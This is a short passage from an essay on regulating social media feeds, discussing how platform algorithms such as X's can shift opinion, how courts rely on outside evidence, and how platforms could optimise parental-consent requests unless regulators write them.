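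The objection is more serious when the subject is the regulation of feeds. X's algorithm shifted opinions on current issues, and people read about this one in their feeds too. A platform's owner could promote posts on one side of it. Courts and legislatures have some protection because they also rely on testimony, published experiments and documents that a company must hand over. For example, the Dutch judges who ruled on Meta's menus didn't have to rely on their own preferences in videos.

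Platforms can also influence a decision at the moment someone makes it. A company that must ask parents for consent could test several versions of the request and keep the one that most parents accept. It would then be optimising the parent's answer just as it optimises the child's feed. Regulators could prevent this by writing the request themselves and requiring every platform to use it.
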